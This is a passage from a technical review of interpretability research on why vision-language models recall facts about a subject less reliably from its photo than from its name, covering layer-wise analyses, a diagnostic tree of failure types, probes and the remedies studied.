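*LatentLens* seems to contradict this. It compared visual tokens with words in context, taken from about three million image captions. For instance, a visual token from a church tower matched "clocks" in the phrase "large stone tower with gold clocks". GPT-5 then judged whether the five closest words described the image. Across 15 models, it judged that they did for 68 percent of the visual tokens, compared with 32 percent when the method used starting vectors and 24 percent with the logit lens.

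The two results are compatible because the visual tokens resemble word vectors from the middle layers, not the starting vectors. The tokens are more like word vectors than the low similarities suggest, but they may still not suit the early MLPs.

The words that *LatentLens* finds also don't show that a visual token identifies a particular person or place. Most of them describe something visible, such as an object or a color, and words like "tower" and "clocks" don't specify which tower is in the image. The captions describe everyday scenes and seldom name a landmark or a celebrity, so the method has few names to find.

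A clear description also does not mean that the model can use the information. Models with the DINOv2 encoder, which learned from images without text, had visual tokens about as interpretable as those of other models but wrote much worse captions. The *LatentLens* experiments did not test how the descriptions relate to what a model does.

The backbone also changes visual tokens less than it changes word tokens. In the models that kept the backbone's weights fixed, visual vectors often had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with their starting vectors through the middle layers, while the similarity for word vectors often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. In Qwen2-VL, whose backbone was also trained on images, the similarity for visual tokens fell from 0.96 to 0.10. Training on images may lead the backbone to process visual tokens more thoroughly.

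In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) found further signs of this stability in the small model PaliGemma-3B. When they copied visual vectors from layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17, the output hardly changed. Doing the same with the text vectors changed it drastically. They conclude that the visual vectors change little, but the output may also have stayed similar because the necessary image information had already reached the text vectors before layer 15. They asked the model how many objects the image showed, so the experiment didn't involve stored facts.

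### The conflict over early and late layers

In 7-billion-parameter LLaVA models, Basu and colleagues traced the recall of facts about images to MLP layers 1 to 4, whereas Cohen and colleagues found that information about the subject doesn't finish moving from the image tokens to the text tokens until around layer 20. The model can't finish retrieving a fact before the subject is available.

The difference probably arises because Basu and colleagues replaced "this building" in the question with "Taj Mahal", while Cohen and colleagues changed the visual tokens.

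The word swap adds a second subject to the prompt. "Taj Mahal" is a written name, so the early MLPs can enrich it with facts such as its city, Agra. Restoring the clean MLP outputs in layers 1 to 4 would interrupt this enrichment, so the early effect may show where the model processes the name "Taj Mahal" rather than where it recalls facts about the building in the photo.

This reading would also explain why the effect is in the early MLPs, where language models enrich names. Replacing the photo instead of the words would test it. If the early effect at "this building" disappeared, the competing name was probably causing it.

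However, the early MLPs seem to matter for images in some models. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave models a false statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked about the entity by name or with a photo. They used only entities the models could recognize and facts they could recall. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the stored answer instead of the false one in 2 percent of cases when given the building's name and 83 percent when given a photo. For other facts, such as birth years, there was no difference.

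The experimenters then removed MLP outputs at the visual tokens, five layers at a time. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the outputs of early layers shifted the model most from the stored answer toward the false one. This agrees with the early site that Venhoff and colleagues found in the same two models.

For names, blocking attention to the false statement made the stored answer much more likely, mostly by changing the later MLP outputs. Paraselli and colleagues conclude that when the model is given a name, it connects the subject with the false statement early and can suppress its stored fact, but when it is given a photo, it makes this connection too late. Copying visual vectors from late layers into the first layer brought the share of stored answers for photos close to that for names.

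The two models therefore seem to add facts to an image early but connect it with a written name late. This is possible if visual tokens can activate stored facts without first taking the form of a name. Language models can apparently also recall a fact before researchers can decode the subject's name from its vector. If so, a late match between an image and a name doesn't necessarily mean that recall is late.

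### Writing the name down first

If a model has trouble connecting an image with its stored facts, writing the subject's name first should help, as it does with two-hop questions in text. Venhoff and colleagues asked each model to describe the image, identify the subject and summarize what it knew before answering. The backbones received a similar instruction but already had the name.

Written reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 7.8 points with images and 3.9 points with names across the 14 models in the table above. The accuracy gap between names and images disappeared in Pixtral-12B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and shrank from 16 to 8 points in LLaVA-1.5-13B. This supports the view that these models have many of the missing facts but can't recall them directly from the image.

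But the results are too uneven for this to be the whole explanation. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point, although it could name every subject in its test. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the loss to less structured responses. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points and ended up 8 points ahead of its backbone, so access to the name can't explain the whole gain. Useful details in the image or differences in training could explain the rest.

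Written reasoning also helps less when the prompt contains false information. In experiments by Paraselli and colleagues, reasoning reduced the difference between photos and names from about 27 to 16 points in Gemma-3-12B, but left it at about 31 points in Ministral-3-8B and increased it from 24 to 27 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### Training and newer models

The models with the smallest gaps trained on far more images than LLaVA. Gemma 3 trained on images and text together, while Qwen2.5-VL started from a language model and then trained on more than four trillion tokens of multimodal data. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that either approach can teach a model to use its existing recall mechanism with images. An adapter design therefore doesn't necessarily cause a large gap.

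Size may also help, since LLaVA-1.6-34B had a gap of 12 points on PopVQA, compared with 18 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. But size alone doesn't close the gap, because Pixtral-Large, with 124 billion parameters, still had a gap of 12 points. These models also differ in their data, encoders and training methods, so the comparisons don't show which difference narrows it. Training the same model on increasing amounts of image data would be a better test.

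More image training could help even if the model doesn't recognize entities any earlier. In text, small models learned to look up a second fact in their upper layers only when training required it. A vision-language model that has seen few questions about facts beyond the image may likewise not have learned this step. This would explain why the gap is just as large for entities that the model can identify early.

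Newer models still answer more questions from names than from images. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, tested them on 1,090 cultural concepts, such as regional dishes and the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument:

| Model | Facts from the name | Facts from the image | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67.7% | 40.2% | 44.6% |
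| Gemma 3 27B | 52.2% | 33.7% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 47.1% | 28.1% | 36.3% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 38.9% | 20.1% | 25.7% |

These gaps of 18 to 28 points are larger than most of those in the earlier tests, but they include concepts that the models didn't recognize. If GPT-5.2 answered only for the concepts it recognized, and did so as accurately as it does from names, it would score about 30 percent from images. It actually scored 40.2 percent, and the other three models also did better than this calculation predicts. Failed recognition could therefore account for the whole gap. But the models probably know more about the concepts they recognize, and an image can provide clues without revealing the name, so the models could still have trouble recalling facts from images.

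*Tanawpamana* (2026) reports a similar difference for Philippine heritage sites, where models gave a site's area much more reliably from its name than from an image. Measuring how much of these newer gaps comes from recall would require testing only subjects the models recognize, as in PopVQA.

Nikandrou and colleagues also edited models to name concepts they had failed to recognize. The edits usually taught the models the name but seldom enabled them to answer other questions about the concept from its image. A model can thus learn to produce the word "nadaswaram" from a photo without connecting the photo to what it already knows about the instrument.

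## Using the stages to diagnose wrong answers about images

A model may answer a question about a photo incorrectly because the photo is unclear, because it doesn't recognize the subject, because it fails to retrieve a fact it has learned about the subject, or because it never learned the fact. It helps to know which step failed, since a sharper photo, the subject's name and an encyclopedia entry would each fix a different problem.

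### Four tests and five outcomes

In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo and colleagues trace each answer through a tree of yes-or-no tests:

1. Does the model recognize the subject? It has to say yes when asked whether the photo shows the right subject, and no for three others of the same type.
2. If it doesn't, is the photo too poor? If so, the outcome is a visual-evidence failure. If not, it is an unknown entity.
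3. If the model does recognize the subject, does it answer the original question correctly? If so, the outcome is a success.
4. If its answer is wrong, does it answer correctly once the question includes the subject's name? If so, the fact is unrecallable. If not, it is unknown.

In one example, the model sees a photo of a pale tussock moth and is asked, "What area is this insect native to?" It answers "The East Coast of North America", although the moth is native to Europe and Asia. When asked whether the insect is a pale tussock moth, it says yes. If it also says no to three other insects, it passes the first test. The experimenters then repeat the original question using the moth's name, with the photo still in the prompt. They label the fact unrecallable if the model now answers correctly and unknown if it is wrong again.

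The model fails the first test on a photo of Mukden Palace in Shenyang. When asked which country the complex is in, it answers "In Beijing", and it then identifies the complex as the Forbidden City. The Forbidden City is in Beijing, so the model seems to have recalled a true fact about the wrong subject.

The second test needs poor photos, but the datasets contain mostly clear ones. Vo and colleagues therefore took photos that a model had recognized and degraded them in four steps, each adding blur, noise and compression and lowering the resolution. They kept the first version in which the model no longer confirmed the subject's name. They also matched the number of these photos to the number of unknown entities, so the data can't show how often poor photos cause errors in practice.

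### Where the errors occur

The tests used 4,863 questions from PopVQA and 2,116 questions about plants and animals from iNaturalist. The four models were Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Vo and colleagues had removed every question that any of these models could answer with a blank white image, which is one reason for the low success rates. The ranges below cover all four models and leave out the degraded photos:

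| Outcome | PopVQA | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown fact | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |
| Unknown entity | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Unrecallable fact | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
| Success (best model) | 34.9% (Gemma) | 20.8% (Llama) |

Unrecallable facts account for a minority of the errors but a large share of the facts the models can supply. On PopVQA, they made up at least 14.4 percent of the questions for every model, and Gemma answered 34.9 percent correctly. So for at least 29 percent of the facts Gemma could supply about subjects it recognized, it had to be given the name.

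That share may be too high for two reasons. Only wrong answers are retested, so the new wording alone may correct some of them, with no chance for it to make correct answers wrong. The recognition test is also lenient, since confirming a name is easier than coming up with it. If a model can confirm "Mukden Palace" but couldn't have named it, supplying the name may fix its answer, and the tree then counts a recognition problem as a recall problem.

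"Unknown" may also be too strong a word for facts that the name doesn't bring out. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested text-only recall of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro could reproduce 95 to 98 percent of the facts when given the passage that led up to them, but without written reasoning they failed to answer ordinary questions about a quarter to a third of them. Smaller models lack many of the facts. Even the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 couldn't reproduce 23 percent of them, so the "unknown" group in the smaller models that Vo and colleagues tested probably mixes missing facts with facts that are hard to reach.

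### Predicting the failure before the answer

For each test, Vo and colleagues trained a probe to predict the result from vectors that the model computes before it writes anything. The probes read several of the later layers, either at the last visual token or at the last eight positions of the prompt. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch of the tree gives the probability of an outcome:

$$P(\text{unrecallable}) = P(\text{recognized}) \cdot P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{recognized}) \cdot P(\text{name helps} \mid \text{recognized, wrong})$$

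With invented probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the result is about 0.25.

The table shows the linear probes' average scores, measured as the area under the precision-recall curve times 100. A probe scores high when it ranks the cases it should find above the others. A random ranking scores about the percentage of such cases in the data.

| What the probe predicts | Last visual token | Last eight prompt positions | Random ranking |
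|---|---|---|---|
| The model recognizes the subject | 86.7 | 79.4 | 74.5 |
| The photo is too poor | 97.0 | 65.9 | 31.4 |
| The answer is correct | 36.0 | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| The name helps | 33.2 | 52.3 | 49.8 |

This pattern is expected when the image comes before the question. The visual tokens can help predict recognition, but they contain little information about whether the model will answer this particular question.

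The degraded photos probably account for part of the recognition score. They make up half of the unrecognized cases and are almost perfectly identifiable from the visual tokens. When Vo and colleagues trained the probes on PopVQA and tested them on iNaturalist, the recognition score fell to 74.7, about what a random ranking would score on the combined data.

Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), in *HALP*, also found that probes predict wrong answers better at the end of the prompt than at the last visual token, with an average AUROC across eight models of 0.87 versus 0.69. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. The 10,000 questions came from six benchmarks, so the probes may partly have learned which types of question are hard.

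The last row of the table is difficult to interpret. Vo and colleagues call the signal weak because even a larger probe scored only 53.5, compared with 49.8 for a random ranking. But the visual-token score of 33.2 doesn't fit that baseline. If half of the cases were unrecallable, the lowest possible score would be about 31, so a probe scoring 33.2 would have ranked nearly every case backwards. In the full data, only about a quarter to a third of these cases are unrecallable. If the probes were tested on that mixture, a random ranking would score about 25 to 35, and the signal at the end of the prompt would be clearer than the comparison with 49.8 suggests.

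### Matching the remedy to the failure

Vo and colleagues then used the predicted outcome to choose a remedy, which GPT-5 provided. The original model answered again with this help.

| Predicted outcome | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Visual-evidence failure | GPT-5 generates a clearer version of the photo |
| Unknown entity | GPT-5 names the subject and briefly describes it |
| Unrecallable fact | The model names the subject, and GPT-5 puts that name into the question |
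| Unknown fact | The model names the subject, and GPT-5 supplies one to three relevant facts |
| Success | None |

Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it went from 6.3 to 45.6 percent on iNaturalist and from 30.1 to 64.3 percent on PopVQA.

These gains are relative to the same model's answers without help. In most cases, the largest part came from questions in the "unknown fact" branch, where GPT-5 could supply the answer. Vo and colleagues didn't compare their method with giving the same help on every question or choosing remedies at random. The experiment therefore shows that help from a stronger model improves answers, but not how much of the improvement comes from the diagnosis.

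If a model knows a fact but can't recall it, treating the fact as unknown may reduce accuracy only slightly here, because supplying the fact helps in both cases. The distinction matters more for efficiency, since a model that knows the fact needs only the subject's name, which it may be able to provide itself.

### Detecting a failed link between image and knowledge

Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, focused on cases where a model knows both the subject and the fact but doesn't connect them. They wrote questions about everyday objects, dishes and landmarks. For each model, they kept a question only if the model could identify the subject in the photo and could answer when given both the photo and the subject's name. They dropped questions the model could answer from an uninformative image, such as random pixels.

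Across seven models, accuracy averaged 84.7 percent with only the name and 42.1 percent with only the photo. The filters exaggerate this gap because they kept only questions that the model had already answered correctly with the name in the prompt. A separate test used handwritten digits and sums such as "the digit in the image + 17". Accuracy was 98.7 percent when the digit was given in the question and 31.3 percent when it appeared only in the image. These sums require no stored fact about an entity, so part of the problem may be a general difficulty with using information from an image in a further step.

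Ashok and colleagues then looked for signs of failure inside a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model. In the vocabulary projection, correct answers gained most of their probability in layers 15 to 25, while wrong ones often gained it later. Linear probes on layer 20 detected failures with 93 to 99 percent accuracy on the four filtered datasets, compared with 53 to 81 percent for always predicting the more common outcome.

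On OK-VQA, which contains ordinary questions that require outside knowledge, the probe's accuracy was only 64 percent, compared with 51 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. Wrong answers there can also come from misrecognition or missing knowledge, and the filters had removed such cases from the other datasets. Repeated questions are another, simpler possible explanation for the high scores on those datasets. Each filtered question appeared with five different photos, so if the same question was in both the training and test data, a probe could learn which questions LLaVA gets wrong.

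Even so, the probe helped decide when LLaVA should decline to answer. It let LLaVA answer 66.6 percent of the OK-VQA questions, with an error rate of 39.2 percent. A cutoff based on the probability LLaVA assigned to its own answer let it answer 58 percent, with an error rate of 42.1 percent.

### Reasoning toward the right subject

A model that reasons in writing can name the subject before it recalls a fact, so recognizing the subject should be the main obstacle. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, found this in four recent models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B. They used 1,257 questions from ViQuAE, another dataset about entities in images, and had GPT-6 Luna read the reasoning behind each wrong answer. In 76.3 percent of the wrong answers, the model had misidentified the subject. When they replaced the photo with the subject's name, the models answered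 84.9 percent of those questions correctly.

Vo and colleagues found more unknown facts than unknown entities. The experiments differ in their models and questions, and also in their tests, since the models in the ViQuAE experiment had to come up with the name themselves.

Min and colleagues tested what helps a model find the right name. They chose subjects that a model recognized in some attempts but not in others, and took a line of reasoning that had ended in a wrong name. Just before the first wrong candidate, they inserted either a distinctive visual clue or a general description of the image, and let the model continue. The clue raised accuracy by 13.3 points over inserting nothing, and the description raised it by 2.1. When inserted after the wrong name, the clue still added 7.2 points, but the description didn't help.

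GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the answer, supplied the clues, and the experimenters kept only those that let GPT-6 Luna name the subject without the image. The models can evidently use a good clue, but the experiment doesn't show whether they can find one themselves.

Min and colleagues trained two small Qwen3.5 models with ClueRL, a method that rewards correct answers and gives an additional reward to the words in the reasoning that state a clue. Before training, the 9-billion-parameter model relied on the lake's shape in an aerial photo of the Dead Sea and answered "Sea of Galilee". After training, it identified the rectangular evaporation ponds at the southern end and named the Dead Sea.

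On subjects that weren't in the training data, recognition improved by 1.9 and 2.1 points over the original models. Rewarding only correct answers raised it by 1.2 points in both models, so the clue reward added less than a point. Accuracy on questions about facts also rose, by 2.0 and 1.6 points, although the training included only questions about names. We would expect this from the stages if the models already knew the facts and lacked only the right subject.

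### From predicting a failure to explaining it

The outcomes in the tree describe behavior. A fact counts as unrecallable if supplying the name corrected the answer, whether the cause was late recognition, missing enrichment or a weak signal from the image. A probe trained on these labels therefore doesn't distinguish between these causes, and it may also rely on something unrelated to them.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, give an example from image captions, where models invent more objects toward the end. A word's position alone predicted whether the object was invented with an average AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.81 for the best detector that reads internal signals. When the experimenters removed the earlier sentences, the scores of two attention-based detectors dropped, and position explained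 more than 90 percent of the drop. Short factual answers don't offer this shortcut, but a probe could instead learn that a model knows more about landmarks than about logos.

A correct answer in a middle layer doesn't prove that the model had the fact and lost it, either. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) studied wrong answers to yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photo. In three models, vocabulary projection ranked the correct answer first in at least one middle layer for 68 to 91 percent of these errors. But the correct answer was "yes" in nearly all of those cases, so the middle layers may rank "yes" first whatever the photo shows.

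Zhang also patched in vectors from questions the model answered correctly, but this almost never corrected the error. This is only weak evidence that the readable answer has no influence, because the inserted vectors came from questions with the opposite answer. Patching is also harder to interpret with images than with text. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that patching only the last position left 90 to 98 percent of outputs unchanged in nine vision-language models, because visual information is spread over many positions.

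A better test of the tree would combine it with the experiment in which Venhoff and colleagues patched into LLaVA the early MLP outputs that its backbone computes from a name. If "unrecallable" identifies facts that the model stores but doesn't retrieve, this patching should correct many of the unrecallable cases and few of the unknown ones.
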